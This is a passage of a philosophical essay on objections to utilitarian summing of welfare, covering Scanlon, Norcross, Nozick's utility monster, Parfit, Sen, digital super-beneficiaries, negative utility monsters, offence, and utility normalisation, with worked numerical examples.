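The best-known example of this complaint comes from Thomas Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), and Bertram (2006) quotes the passage in *Philosophers and the World Cup*. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed, and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury will not get worse if he waits. Scanlon holds that the station must rescue Jones at once,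 however many people are watching. Suppose Jones loses 1,000 units of utility by waiting, and each viewer loses a thousandth of a unit if the match is interrupted. With more than a million viewers, the sum rule requires leaving him there until the match is over.

Scanlon explains his verdict by comparing the objections that each person could raise individually. No viewer's objection to missing part of a match is nearly as strong as Jones's objection to an hour of agony, and the viewers are not allowed to combine theirs. This method also protects the ten, because each of them would lose eight units under H, while each of the ninety would forgo only one under Q. But if we measure an objection only by the size of a gain or loss, M has the strongest objection in the monster case. To refuse M under this method, we must also consider how well off each person already is.

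Utilitarians have answered the charge of ignoring the separateness of persons in several ways. Brink (1993), in *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory*, argues that a utilitarian can respect separateness by giving extra weight to people who are worse off, a version of the priority view. Chappell, in *Separate people have independent value*, argues that a view fully respects separate persons only if it counts five deaths by torture as five times as bad as one, because each victim adds to the badness. Chappell's argument is a good answer to the claim that the sum rule treats people as interchangeable, but it does not address compensation, since all ten still get nothing in return under H even though their losses count in full.

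Alastair Norcross, in *Two Dogmas of Deontology* (2008), divides the charge into two objections. Critics may deny that many small benefits can outweigh a large harm. Or they may grant that the outcome is better overall but deny that it is permissible to bring it about. In his earlier work on headaches, Norcross mainly argues against the first objection.

### Norcross's chain

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, asks whether enough mild headaches could be worse than one person's early death. Most people say no. He starts from the claim, which hardly anybody disputes, that billions of mild headaches are worse than one mild ankle sprain, even though one sprain is worse than one headache. Some number of sprains is likewise worse than one broken ankle. He continues in this way up to severe mutilation, and argues that some number of mutilations is worse than one death. If "worse than" is transitive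 (whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is worse than C), then some finite number of headaches is worse than one death.

A critic can reject one step in the chain by claiming that a single death is worse than any number of lesser harms. Norcross replies that one person's death would then be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe.

Another way out is to give up transitivity. Warren Quinn's example of the self-torturer seems to support this. The self-torturer wears a device with 1,001 settings, from off to agony, and receives $10,000 each time he moves up one. He can never feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to move up, yet at the end he would gladly return all the money to go back to the start. Norcross answers that a man who is silent at the bottom and screaming at the top must have become worse off at some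 of the steps, whether or not he noticed. Norcross also describes the driver of a runaway trolley who must choose whether it kills one person, breaks a million people's legs or gives ten billion people headaches. Without transitivity, each of these outcomes could be worse than one of the others, and the driver would have no permissible choice.

The chain makes it hard to maintain that small harms can never add up to a great one, but it shows only that some number of small harms is enough. The worked case depends on what that number is. If one loss of 8 is as bad as three losses of 4, each loss of 4 is as bad as three losses of 2, and so on down, then ten losses of 8 are as bad as 270 losses of 1. Ninety beneficiaries are then far too few to justify H, so someone could accept every step of Norcross's argument and still choose Q. The chain gives the sum rule's figure of eighty only if the number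 of victims exactly doubles whenever the loss halves.

### The risks people accept for convenience

Norcross also argues that most people already trade lives for small benefits. A 50-mile-per-hour national speed limit in the United States would almost certainly save many lives each year, but few people think the government is obliged to impose one. Ashenfelter and Greenstone's *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* examines the states that raised the limit on rural interstate roads from 55 to 65 after 1987. Speeds rose by about 4% and fatality rates by roughly 35%.

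Norcross then looks for a difference between accepting these deaths and accepting one death to cure a vast number of headaches. Drivers choose to take the risk, but children and pedestrians also die, as do people who breathe the extra pollution. A higher speed limit lets people die rather than killing them, but most people would be just as appalled if someone let a baby drown to catch a train and deliver a headache cure. Nobody knows in advance who the victims of a speed limit will be, but he answers that a law to execute two voters chosen at random next week is no better than one to execute two voters chosen today.

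The speed limit comparison does not settle the worked case. When the ten are drawn by lot, each of the hundred can expect to gain 0.1, just as most road users can expect to gain from faster travel. When everyone knows who the ten are, each of them can expect to lose eight. The speed limit therefore supports a draw more clearly than it supports H, where a majority sacrifices people it has already identified.

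Whether this difference should matter is disputed. According to Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, judging a policy by people's prospects beforehand gives moral importance to irrelevant information about who they are, while judging it by the harms that occur gives counterintuitive verdicts about risks society imposes on its members. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, relies on a similar tension. He holds that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since those risks would cause five deaths on average. Most people would also run such a risk to avoid a day-long headache. These judgements imply that one death is less bad than five million such headaches.

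People may accept a risk that is not justified, even by the sum rule. The economist Arthur van Benthem told Vox that the time drivers saved when speed limits rose in the 1980s was worth far less than the extra lives lost. If he is right, a utilitarian should oppose those increases.

### How often harming a minority would raise the total

Many utilitarians reply that cases like H are rare outside philosophy. R. M. Hare defended this view in *What Is Wrong with Slavery* (1979). He imagined an island whose slaves live better than the free people of a neighbouring island, and conceded that a utilitarian would have to prefer the slavery there. But he thought that real slave owners almost always abuse their power, so people do well to remain firmly convinced that slavery is wrong.

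This reply has some force in the worked case because the margin is only ten units. If fear of being next, guilt or the cost of enforcement took just over a ninth of a unit from each of the ninety, their total gain would fall below 80 and the sum rule would favour Q instead. The figures already include all such effects, but a real calculation that favoured H could easily have left them out.

But the margin grows with the majority. If 9,990 people each gain one unit and the same ten people lose eight, side effects would have to wipe out about 99% of each winner's gain before harming the ten lowered the total. Side effects can also raise the total, because a simple sum includes any pleasure the majority take in the harm itself. Harsanyi proposed leaving out such antisocial preferences.

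## Positive utility monsters

The case of M, whose gain outweighed the losses of a hundred others, is a mild version of an argument in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick described beings who gain far more utility from any sacrifice by others than those others lose. He objected that utilitarianism seems to require that "we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw" to increase total utility. Utility here means welfare, which Nozick describes as net pleasure or happiness.

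The two sentences come from a discussion of animals. Nozick was examining a position he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", which allows people to harm an animal whenever the total benefit is larger than the harm, but never to sacrifice a person for the benefit of others. The monster example puts the reader in the animal's place. Nozick then argues that if people always gain more from killing an animal than the animal loses, they are themselves "utility devourers", and the position lets them sacrifice animals almost without limit. He concludes that utilitarianism is not the whole story even for animals.

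He was attacking the idea that a larger gain to one being is enough to justify a smaller loss to another. He did not object to concentrated wealth as such. His own theory of justice judges a distribution by how it came about, so he could accept one person owning nearly everything if the others had freely handed it over. The economist Gregory Ponthiere, who published a formal analysis of the case in 2024, reads it as an attempt to show utilitarians a result that they themselves would find hard to accept.

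### Three objections in one example

Chappell points out that the case can seem wrong for three separate reasons. The sacrifice may be too much to demand of the people who must make it. Taking their resources or their lives may violate their rights. Or it may be absurd for one individual's interests to outweigh everyone else's. The first two objections also arise in cases without a utility monster. The first applies to a duty to give away almost everything to save strangers, and the second applies to killing one patient to provide organs for five others.

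Chappell isolates the third by considering resources that nobody owns yet. Suppose M and the hundred others find a store of supplies, and each crate would bring M 100 units of welfare or any one of the others 0.9. Nobody has to give anything up, and nobody has a prior right to the crates. The sum rule gives them all to M. Anyone who still finds this wrong must have an objection other than demandingness or theft.

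This remaining objection may not depend on M being only one individual. Nozick wrote of monsters in the plural, and Ponthiere argues that it would be nearly as bad for two or three beings to take everything. Chappell suggests that people object because M is already comfortable and they care more about benefits to those who are badly off. If that is right, the monster illustrates the priority view and poses no extra difficulty for the sum rule.

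### Total and marginal welfare

A being might count as a utility monster because its life contains more welfare than billions of ordinary lives combined, or because it gains more than anyone else from each further unit of resources, even when it already has almost all of them. The first definition concerns total welfare and the second marginal welfare, and a being can meet either without the other.

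Suppose two people, A and B, have 100 units of resources to divide. B's welfare is the square root of B's resources, and A's is seven times the square root of A's. Total welfare is highest when an extra unit would add the same welfare whether it went to A or B, which happens when A has 98 units and B has 2. A's welfare is then about 69 and B's about 1.4. Now suppose A also has an illness that takes away 100 units of welfare, however much A owns. The illness doesn't change what A gains from each unit, so maximizing total welfare still gives A 98 units. But A's welfare is now about -31, far below B's.

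By contrast, a being with a welfare of a billion would receive nothing under the sum rule if no resource could improve its life further. Ponthiere therefore argues that only the marginal definition captures why Nozick's monster receives everything. On his account, a monster only has to gain more from the next unit than any other single person would, because the sum rule gives each unit to whoever benefits most. It doesn't have to gain more from a unit than everyone else combined would gain from a unit each.

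### Parfit's reply

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, had the total definition in mind when he called Nozick's monster "a deep impossibility". He asked readers to picture the world's billions living on starvation rations while the monster gets everything else. A small fraction of its resources would relieve enormous misery. For the total to be highest when the monster keeps that fraction, its life would have to be millions of times as good as anyone's we know. Parfit thought that nobody could imagine, even dimly, a life a million times more worth living than that of the luckiest person they knew, and that this cast doubt on the force of the example.

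One could defend the example by spreading the benefits over time, so that each sacrifice gives the monster another century of excellent life. Chappell doubts that the extra years would add enough value. He imagines someone choosing between fifty more good years for certain and a gamble with equal chances of a hundred more good years or instant death. Taking the gamble seems irrational, which suggests that a hundred years are less than twice as valuable as fifty. One possible reason is that much of a life's value comes from core projects that a person can complete within a normal lifespan. But a cautious person would refuse the gamble even if a hundred years were exactly twice as good, so this choice does not separate the value of the years from attitudes to risk. The same problem arose with the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem.

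Chappell thinks an upper limit on how good a life can be, if there is one, may explain why Nozick's case seemed so damaging. Readers picture a creature only somewhat happier than themselves and correctly judge that sacrificing everyone to it would do far more harm than good. The sum rule implies the same about that creature. He accepts that this will not persuade readers who insist they can imagine a monster without such a limit.

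Ponthiere replies to Parfit that a marginal monster does not need a life millions of times better than other people's. This is true of the definition, but it resolves only part of Parfit's difficulty. If eight billion people each fall from 10 to 0, a lone monster must gain more than 80 billion units for the change to be an improvement under the sum rule. A monster that starts at an ordinary level must therefore end at a level Parfit thought unimaginable. To avoid this, the monster must start far below zero, as a negative utility monster does, or many beings must share the gain.

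Parfit described a utility monster made of many people. If ten billion people each have a welfare of 100, their total welfare is one trillion. If two trillion people each have a welfare of 1, so that their lives are barely worth living, the total is two trillion. Parfit called the claim that the second outcome is better the Repugnant Conclusion, and he called the huge population "another Utility Monster". Understanding this monster doesn't require imagining an unearthly level of happiness, because only the number of lives is extreme.

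### Edgeworth's capacity for pleasure and Sen's disabled person

The idea that some people are more efficient at turning resources into happiness is much older than Nozick's book, and it was first used to recommend how resources should be distributed. In *The Hedonical Calculus*, an essay he reprinted in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth looked for the distribution of resources and labour, and the size and quality of the population, that would bring the greatest possible happiness. He drew on psychophysics, the measurement of how sensations grow as a stimulus increases, and assumed that each individual's capacity for pleasure depended on their place in the evolutionary order.

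Edgeworth defined one person as having a greater capacity for pleasure than another if they got more pleasure both from any given amount of resources and from any given addition to it. He concluded that people with equal capacities should have equal shares, and people with greater capacities larger ones. He thought this might justify privileges for the talented, the well-born and men. He had not measured anybody's capacity, and his ranking largely matched the social order he lived in.

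Amartya Sen used the same reasoning to criticise the sum rule in *On Economic Inequality* (1973). He imagined a disabled person who gets half as much welfare as a healthy person from any level of income. The sum rule gives the disabled person less income. If the healthy person's welfare is again the square root of their income, the rule divides an income of 100 into 80 for the healthy person and 20 for the disabled person.

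| Division of income | Disabled person's welfare | Healthy person's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 each | 7.1 | 14.1 | 21.2 |
| 20 to the disabled person, 80 to the healthy person | 4.5 | 17.9 | 22.4 |

The disabled person has half the other person's welfare when their incomes are equal, and only a quarter under the sum rule. Sen proposed the weak equity axiom, which requires that someone who would be worse off than another person at every level of income receive more income than that person. The sum rule violates this axiom because it compares only gains and losses in welfare, not levels of welfare.

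Parfit's reply does not apply here because the healthy person is not a utility monster and both lives are easy to imagine. But the example depends on how the disability affects marginal welfare. Someone who needs a wheelchair may gain far more from the money to buy one than a healthy person would from the same amount, in which case the sum rule favours the disabled person. The rule neglects people whose hardships money does little to relieve.

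### People who live longer

Ponthiere looked for marginal monsters among people with long lives. His model divides a fixed stock of resources between N people with a normal lifespan and O people who live K times as long. Everyone gets the same welfare from the same consumption in a given year, with diminishing returns. A long-lived person has to spread any given amount over more years, so an extra unit adds more to their welfare. The sum rule therefore gives everyone the same amount per year, so a long-lived person receives K times as much over a lifetime.

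Whether this makes the long-lived monsters depends on how little the others have left. Ponthiere writes S for a chosen fraction of an equal share. The long-lived are a "collective utility monster" at that level if the sum rule leaves each ordinary person with S times an equal share or less. If the total stock is X, an equal share is X/(N + O), while the sum rule gives an ordinary person X/(N + KO). Comparing the two yields the condition:

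K ≥ 1/S + (1/S − 1) × N/O

If the two groups are equally large, the long-lived must live at least 19 times as long as the others to leave them with a tenth of an equal share. A single long-lived person among a hundred others would need to live 910 normal lifetimes to do the same. The biblical Methuselah, who lived 969 years, or about twelve normal lifetimes, would leave each of a hundred neighbours with roughly 90% of an equal share.

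Ponthiere uses Australia as a real example, where the median age at death is 84 for women and 78 for men. Splitting the population at the median gives two halves whose average lifespans differ by 25 to 30 years, an advantage of about 40% for the longer-lived half. The shorter-lived half would receive about 83% of an equal share. Ponthiere acknowledges that most people would not call this predation.

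The model supports his claim that monsters need not be exotic, but only because it treats being a monster as a matter of degree. It also shows that the sum rule can seem fair from year to year but unfair over whole lives. People who die early miss out on decades of life, and the rule also gives them fewer resources. Nozick would object to the transfer at any value of S, because he rejected differences in marginal welfare as a reason to take from anyone.

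### Super-beneficiaries among digital minds

Parfit's objection relied on the limits of lives like ours. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that conscious software might not have those limits. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare a "super-beneficiary", because they find "monster" pejorative. They distinguish it from a "super-patient", whose interests count for more because of its higher moral status. Nozick had imagined similar beings, visitors from another planet who claim to have passed through fourteen further stages of moral development and to be entitled to sacrifice people for their own well-being.

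Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, three of which concern the resources that life requires. Software can reproduce as fast as someone can supply the hardware, each mind may need few resources to run, and it may think thousands or even millions of times faster than a person, fitting many years of experience into one calendar year. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

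Designers could also remove the boredom and tolerance that reduce human enjoyment, and could perhaps create pleasures more intense than any brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom support the second possibility with an evolutionary argument. A fire can end all of an animal's chances of reproducing within moments, while no single meal or mating offers a comparable gain, so natural selection would tend to make the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. A designed mind need not have this imbalance.

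If welfare means getting what one wants, a digital mind could have preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as that at least fourteen stars exist. It might also have extraordinarily strong preferences, although Shulman and Bostrom note that comparing the strength of preferences between minds requires a common scale. If welfare includes goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds could have more of those too. The ninth route is size, because it would be a coincidence if minds on the human scale produced the most welfare per unit of resources. Much smaller or much larger minds may do better.

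No single theory of welfare makes all nine routes relevant, and every route depends on digital minds having interests that count morally. Shulman and Bostrom assume that suitably designed AI could be conscious. If so, they think at least one route would probably produce a utility monster, because the routes are so varied.

They also argue that people who reject utilitarianism would still face the problem. Suppose a government pays every person a basic income and digital minds qualify. If these minds multiply quickly, an equal payment soon falls below what a human needs to survive. If officials instead aim for equal benefits, nearly all the money goes to the minds that are cheapest to support. Equal voting rights would let the same minds control taxes and property law.

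Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. Under the sum rule, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They estimate that it could also be more than 90% as good for humans as giving humans everything, because they expect digital minds to create wealth many orders of magnitude greater than today's. Without that growth, a 0.01% share would be a disaster for humanity.

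The compromise also needs protection after the super-beneficiaries exist, because under the sum rule they should still get the last 0.01%. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. They add that limits on reproduction might be fair if we would accept the same limits for humans who could produce a baby every few minutes. Parents might have to post a bond for each child's support, and anyone who made copies of themselves might have to share one vote with them. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether it is wrong to design a mind to consent to such terms.

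*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom fail to distinguish one individual outweighing others from a large group doing so. Their definition describes an efficient individual, but their first route relies on there being many individuals. The difference affects whether majority voting can protect humans. A single M loses a vote by 100 to 1, but a billion copies of an ordinary digital mind would win one easily. Humans would then be in the position of the ten in the worked case, with both majority voting and the sum rule against them.

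Another response, group prioritarianism, is meant to explain why replacing humanity would make the world worse even if only welfare matters. Suppose the resources that support one happy human could instead support ten digital minds, each with a hundred times that person's welfare. Each replacement would raise both total and average welfare. It would also be an improvement under the ordinary priority view, which gives less weight to welfare at high levels but still counts every new happy life as a gain. Group prioritarianism applies the diminishing weight to each group's total welfare, so adding members to a group whose total is already enormous adds little value.

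With a square-root weighting and digital minds that are a thousand times as efficient as humans, the best division gives humans about 0.1% of resources. If the minds are ten thousand times as efficient, the human share is about 0.01%, the same as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. A logarithmic weighting gives humans close to half. The result therefore depends heavily on the formula and on who counts as a group. If everybody belongs to one group, the theory does nothing to prevent replacement, and if each individual is a separate group, it becomes the ordinary priority view. The theory can also favour a small, privileged group over a vast, poor one, by ranking the addition of a single tolerable life to the small group above doubling the welfare of everyone in the large one.

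## Negative utility monsters

A negative utility monster outweighs everyone else because of how badly it fares. The name covers two quite different beings. One suffers so much that relieving it matters more than anything else people could do with the same resources. The other is so distressed by what people do that its distress works as a veto on their behaviour. Barta, who sorts utility monsters into breeds, thinks some are probably acceptable and others really are monstrous. One of these two may well be acceptable and the other monstrous, so a limit that suits one may be wrong for the other.

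Utility here means welfare. Distress counts because it makes a person's life worse, whether or not that person also wants others to stop causing it.

### A being in endless agony

Chappell sketched the sufferer on his blog in 2018 and published the full argument in the journal *Utilitas* in 2021. He wanted to test the idea that one individual's interests should never outweigh everyone else's. A happy monster is a poor test if there is a limit to how good a life can be, but he agrees with Parfit that suffering has no such limit.

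It is hard to believe that there is a limit to how bad a life can get. If there were, a second thousand years of torture would not make life any worse for someone who had reached the limit in the first thousand. A limit to how good a life can get is easier to accept if the projects that matter most fit into an ordinary lifespan. Someone who thinks that every pleasant day improves a life by the same amount will not see this contrast, but also has no reason to call Nozick's happy monster impossible.

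Chappell therefore imagines a Negative Utility Monster (NUM) that lives for an arbitrarily long time, suffers immensely at every moment and cannot die. Its agony at any moment need not be worse than pain that people actually feel. Only its duration is extreme, much as only the number of lives is extreme in Parfit's monster made of many people.

A reader of the 2018 post objected that killing NUM would raise its welfare to zero and leave everyone else with their cake, so NUM has to be unkillable. Real people in agony can die, however. Under a rule that only adds up welfare, a painless death counts as one way of relieving them, and it may be the one that takes the fewest resources.

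Suppose people find a large pile of resources that nobody owns. Anything in the pile that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare NUM a year of torture. The sum rule gives NUM the whole pile, which Chappell finds very plausible. This is the same as the case in which M and a hundred others found unowned crates, except that M was comfortable and NUM is in agony. Anyone who accepts that NUM should get the whole pile has given up the principle that one individual may never outweigh everybody else.

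### Why Nozick's monster seems worse

Chappell offers two explanations for the difference in people's reactions. One is that the upper limit on happiness leads readers to picture a happy monster whose gains are too small to justify the sacrifice. This mistake can't occur with the negative utility monster, since there is no limit to how much it can suffer.

The other explanation is the priority view, under which the gains of NUM, the worst-off individual in existence, have much higher priority than those of Nozick's monster, which is already well off.

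If readers have misjudged the size of the monster's gains, their reaction doesn't count against the sum rule. If they are responding to how well off the monster is, they disagree with the sum rule, though only for the familiar reason that it ignores people's levels of welfare. Chappell thinks utilitarians can tolerate that disagreement. Some regard the priority view as a minor variation on their own. Others treat it as a useful rule of thumb, because money usually does more for the poor and there is more room to improve a bad life than a good one.

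Sen's example of the disabled person suggests that the upper limit does not fully explain objections to the sum rule, because people can object to the rule in this case without imagining an extraordinary life.

### Ten sufferers and ten resources

An anonymous referee suggested a case in which some people might prefer to spread benefits widely, even though doing so conflicts with the priority view. NUM has a welfare of -220 and nine other people are at -200. Each of ten units of a resource would raise NUM's welfare by two points or any other person's by one.

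| Division | NUM | Each of the nine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any help | -220 | -200 | -2,020 |
| One unit each | -218 | -199 | -2,009 |
| All ten units to NUM | -200 | -200 | -2,000 |

Giving everything to NUM produces the higher total, puts everyone on the same level and leaves the worst-off person as well off as possible, but the equal division would win a vote by nine to one. Chappell rejects the equal division, arguing that identical treatment is fair among people with identical interests, and that it is unfair to treat those with greater needs the same as those who are already better off. He admits that he could be wrong about the case, but doubts that anyone could be confident enough of the opposite view to base a strong objection on it.

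The figures support him. Compared with giving everything to NUM, the equal division leaves NUM 18 points worse off and each of the nine one point better off. All ten are also suffering terribly, so the nine can't claim that their need is of a different kind.

But the example happens to run out of units just as NUM becomes as well off as the others. With twenty units, the sum rule would give them all to NUM, even after it became the best off of the ten, because NUM gains more from each unit. NUM would rise to -180 while the other nine stayed at -200, and concern for the worst off would then favour the nine. So the intuition that NUM should come first supports the sum rule only while NUM is worse off than everyone else.

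### When other people must pay for the relief

Chappell then asks whether people should hand over resources they already hold, even if they die as a result. He supposes that there will be no future generations, so humanity can either enjoy its last few years or end itself early to relieve NUM. The sum rule requires everyone to die. Chappell grants that this is much less obviously correct than giving NUM unowned resources, but he still considers it defensible.

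He thinks people who resist may be favouring themselves because they happen to hold what NUM needs. Losing his life would be very bad for him, he writes, but not nearly as bad as centuries of agony would be for NUM.

The charge of bias is strongest for things like land and food, which could just as easily have belonged to NUM. It is weaker for lives, because people do not come to have their lives in the way they come to own a field. A critic can therefore accept very heavy taxes for NUM's benefit and still deny that anyone has to die for it or may kill for it.

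The scale of the case is another reason for caution. Chappell compares one life with centuries of agony, but the sum rule has to weigh eight billion lives. If each death spared NUM five hundred years, NUM would have to face four trillion years of agony, nearly 300 times the age of the universe. This does not refute the sum rule, since every death would still bring the same relief. But people can easily compare one death with five centuries of torture, while the total is almost impossible to picture, so their reactions to the whole case are weak evidence for either side.

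Critics also cannot use one of the usual arguments for protecting a minority. Scanlon's method of comparing individual objections protected Jones from the viewers, but it favours NUM, who is worse off than any single human and has more at stake. To side with humanity, a critic must either add people's objections together or appeal to a right against being sacrificed. The priority view strengthens NUM's claim further. Chappell notes Theron Pummer's worry about a "priority monster" so badly off that its slightest relief would justify great harm to everyone else.

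### Distress as a veto

Suppose a hundred people have a private religious practice that is worth 0.9 units of welfare to each of them. One other person, D, is so horrified to know about it that D's welfare falls from 10 to -90. The hundred gain 90 units in total and D loses 100, so the sum rule forbids the practice, although a vote would have allowed it by 100 to 1.

A majority can hold the same kind of veto. In the worked case, let Q be a society where ten people practise a minority religion, and let H be the same society after a ban on that religion. The ban relieves each of the other ninety people of one unit of disgust and harms each of the ten by eight units. Nobody here is a utility monster, but the majority's disgust adds up to 90 units against the minority's 80 units of harm, so the sum rule requires the ban.

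Legal philosophers discuss milder versions of this problem under the heading of offence. *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* (Simpson, 2018) examines the most comprehensive modern account, Joel Feinberg's *Offense to Others* (1985). Feinberg compared offence to a nuisance such as a rancid smell or a piercing noise, which need not set back anyone's interests but captures people's attention and stops them going about their business. He asked readers to imagine travelling to an important appointment on a bus where other passengers eat vomit or mutilate a corpse.

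Feinberg concluded that preventing serious offence is always a good reason for a law, but often not a sufficient one. The reason is weaker if the offence is mild or easy to avoid, and the conduct may serve a purpose important enough to outweigh it. He also gave speech special protection.

D's complaint looks weak by these standards. A passenger on the bus can't easily get away from the corpse, whereas D never has to see the practice and suffers only from knowing that it exists. This difference doesn't matter under the sum rule, which counts only the amount of distress, so the hundred lose their freedom because D's distress is great enough.

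### Distress that depends on a belief

Simpson distinguishes raw offence, which is an immediate aversion, from processed offence, which lasts because the person dwells on what happened. In his example, Ann unexpectedly sees a man's genitals in public, either because a player's clothing has slipped on a sports field or because a flasher has targeted her. Her first reaction is much the same in both cases, but she is far more likely to be seriously troubled by the flasher, because she understands what he was doing. D's horror is also processed, since it depends on D's conviction that the practice is wrong.

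One could argue that this kind of distress should not count at all. Mill denied that a person's feeling for their own opinion was on a par with someone else's offence at it, just as an owner's desire to keep a purse is not on a par with a thief's desire to take it. Counting moral distress in full would also give people's convictions more influence the more upset they became, even though being upset is no evidence that they are right.

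But Ann's distress at the flasher also depends on a belief, and her belief is true. Grief, fear and humiliation depend on beliefs as well. If we ignored all distress that depends on beliefs, we would ignore much of what a persecuted minority suffers apart from physical injury and material loss.

Some of Feinberg's critics would instead let the law respond only to reasonable offence. This separates Ann from D, but someone must decide what is reasonable. Simpson observes that the people offended in major recent disputes, such as the one over the Danish cartoons of Muhammad in 2005, have mostly belonged to religious minorities whose objects of reverence mean little to the mainstream. If members of the majority decide, they may well find their own distress reasonable and the minority's excessive.

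### What happens when distress is rewarded

Giving weight to distress also gives people a reason to exaggerate it. If D's real loss were 50, the practice would go ahead, but D could stop it by claiming a loss of 100. Others would find the claim hard to check because, as List pointed out, the same behaviour is compatible with different strengths of feeling.

People may also come to feel more distress than they otherwise would. Simpson argues that laws against offensive conduct probably increase the amount of offence in a society by making people more disposed to take it. If he is right, such laws add to the losses of liberty that Feinberg wanted them to prevent. His claim about how people respond to these laws is a conjecture, not a measurement. People may also become more sensitive to each new insult if everyone ignores their distress.

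Distress can grow in this way even if nobody lies about it. A child who gets sweets by throwing tantrums will throw more tantrums, and the misery is real each time.

The people on the other side can respond in the same way. Suppose a kind of satire causes its targets a loss of 50 units, while a ban would cause the satirists a loss of 60. The sum rule allows the satire. If the targets become more sensitive and their loss rises to 70, the rule bans it. If the satirists then come to care more about their freedom, and their loss from a ban rises to 80, the rule allows the satire again. Each decision minimises the loss at the time, but the loss that somebody bears rises from 50 to 60 and then to 70.

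It seems to matter how a sensitivity arose. In a thought experiment by the blogger Yvain, an alien prankster secretly puts electrodes in the brains of everyone in Britain, so that pictures of salmon cause them psychological pain. Giving up such pictures seems like ordinary decency. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, jtk3, changed the story so that the British implant the electrodes themselves and build a tradition of shocking themselves whenever other people publish drawings of King Arthur. The commenter expects them to get much less sympathy, although the pain could be just as bad. But children born into the tradition would feel the pain without having chosen it, and most moral and religious sensitivities come from upbringing.

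Chappell's negative utility monster raises none of these problems, because its agony does not depend on how anyone responds to it. In practice, though, people often can't tell unbearable pain from exaggeration. Treating every report of such pain with suspicion would deter some false claims but also leave some real agony without relief.

### A limit on happiness and a limit on misery

One simple response is to limit how much any individual can count. *Destroying the Utility Monster*, an online post, proposes that everyone's utility should lie between -1 and 1, so that all the good things that happen to a person add up to no more than 1 and all the bad things to no less than -1. This would stop M, NUM and D from overriding a large population, because nobody could have more than two units at stake.

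The upper and lower limits have very different drawbacks. Suppose we keep the original units and the sum rule has a ceiling, which excludes any welfare above 50. It may also have a floor, which excludes any welfare below -50. The table applies these limits to M, to D and to the single victim whose sacrifice would benefit a hundred others.

| Proposal | No limits | Ceiling only | Ceiling and floor |
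|---|---|---|---|
| M rises from 10 to 110 and a hundred others lose 0.9 each | Approved: gain 100, loss 90 | Rejected: gain 40, loss 90 | Rejected: gain 40, loss 90 |
| A victim falls from 10 to -90 and a hundred others gain 0.9 each | Rejected: gain 90, loss 100 | Rejected: gain 90, loss 100 | Approved: gain 90, loss 60 |
| D falls from 10 to -90 and a hundred others gain 0.9 each from their practice | Rejected: gain 90, loss 100 | Rejected: gain 90, loss 100 | Approved: gain 90, loss 60 |

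The ceiling stops M and still protects the victim, and it may have little downside. If Chappell is right that there is a limit to how good a life can be, a ceiling at that limit discards only gains that nobody could have had. If he is wrong, the ceiling discards real happiness and lets others take from M without any recorded loss until M is down to 50, but everyone it affects is extremely well off.

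A floor on utility leaves out extreme agony, which occurs in real life as well as in thought experiments. If the floor is -50, a person who starts at 10 can be counted as losing at most 60 units, so a gain of one unit each for 61 people would justify doing anything to that person. Once the person reaches the floor, further suffering doesn't count, so even the smallest benefit to somebody else would justify another century of torture. The same applies to every member of a persecuted minority, who lose the protection of the calculation when they are suffering most.

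The floor removes D's veto, but D's figures are identical to the victim's, so no floor can both overrule D and protect the victim. To do both, people must consider where the suffering comes from and decide whether D's horror at other people's private lives should count in full. NUM's agony does not come from disapproval of anyone, so it would still count in full, and NUM would keep its claim on everything anyone owns.

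## Putting everyone on the same scale

Applying a ceiling or a floor to welfare requires a common unit for measuring it. Normalisation avoids this requirement by rescaling each person's utilities separately to match everyone else's in some chosen respect, such as the distance between the highest and lowest, and then adding them up. M's preferences could then be no larger than anybody else's in that respect.

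Utility here means strength of preference, which people reveal through the gambles they would accept. The figures in the earlier cases measure welfare, but they can also serve as utilities if everyone gambles to maximise expected welfare.

### Range normalisation

Range normalisation gives a person's worst option a score of 0 and their best a score of 1. Any other option x scores

(u(x) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst))

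A score of 0.7 for x means the person would be indifferent between x and a gamble with a 70% chance of their best option and a 30% chance of their worst. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, Arrow credited the idea to Abraham Kaplan in 1951.

In the monster case, M's utilities of 10 and 110 become 0 and 1, as do the others' utilities of 9.1 and 10. The trade therefore scores 1 and leaving things alone scores 100, so M loses. The margin would be the same if the trade were worth a billion units to M.

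Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, show that adding up these scores is the only rule that meets a weakened version of Arrow's conditions. Their main change was to drop the requirement that the collective ranking ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another. They keep Harsanyi's premises about lotteries and unanimity, add anonymity, and impose three further conditions, in outline:

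- Independence of redundant alternatives: an extra option makes no difference to the ranking of the others if everybody regards it as equivalent to the same lottery over them.
- Consistency: suppose the collective ranks x at least as high as y while one person is indifferent between all options. It still does so if that person comes to care about other options but not about x and y.
- Continuity: a slight change in how one person values one option does not make the collective ranking jump, unless it leaves the collective indifferent between everything.

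Harsanyi's theorem allows any positive weights. In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, Börgers and Choo (2017) explain how similar axioms make the weights equal. They imagine a planner who moves one percentage point of probability from Ruth's best option to her worst, and compensates by moving some probability from Sam's worst option to his best. The amount moved for Sam that leaves the planner indifferent is an exchange rate between Ruth and Sam.

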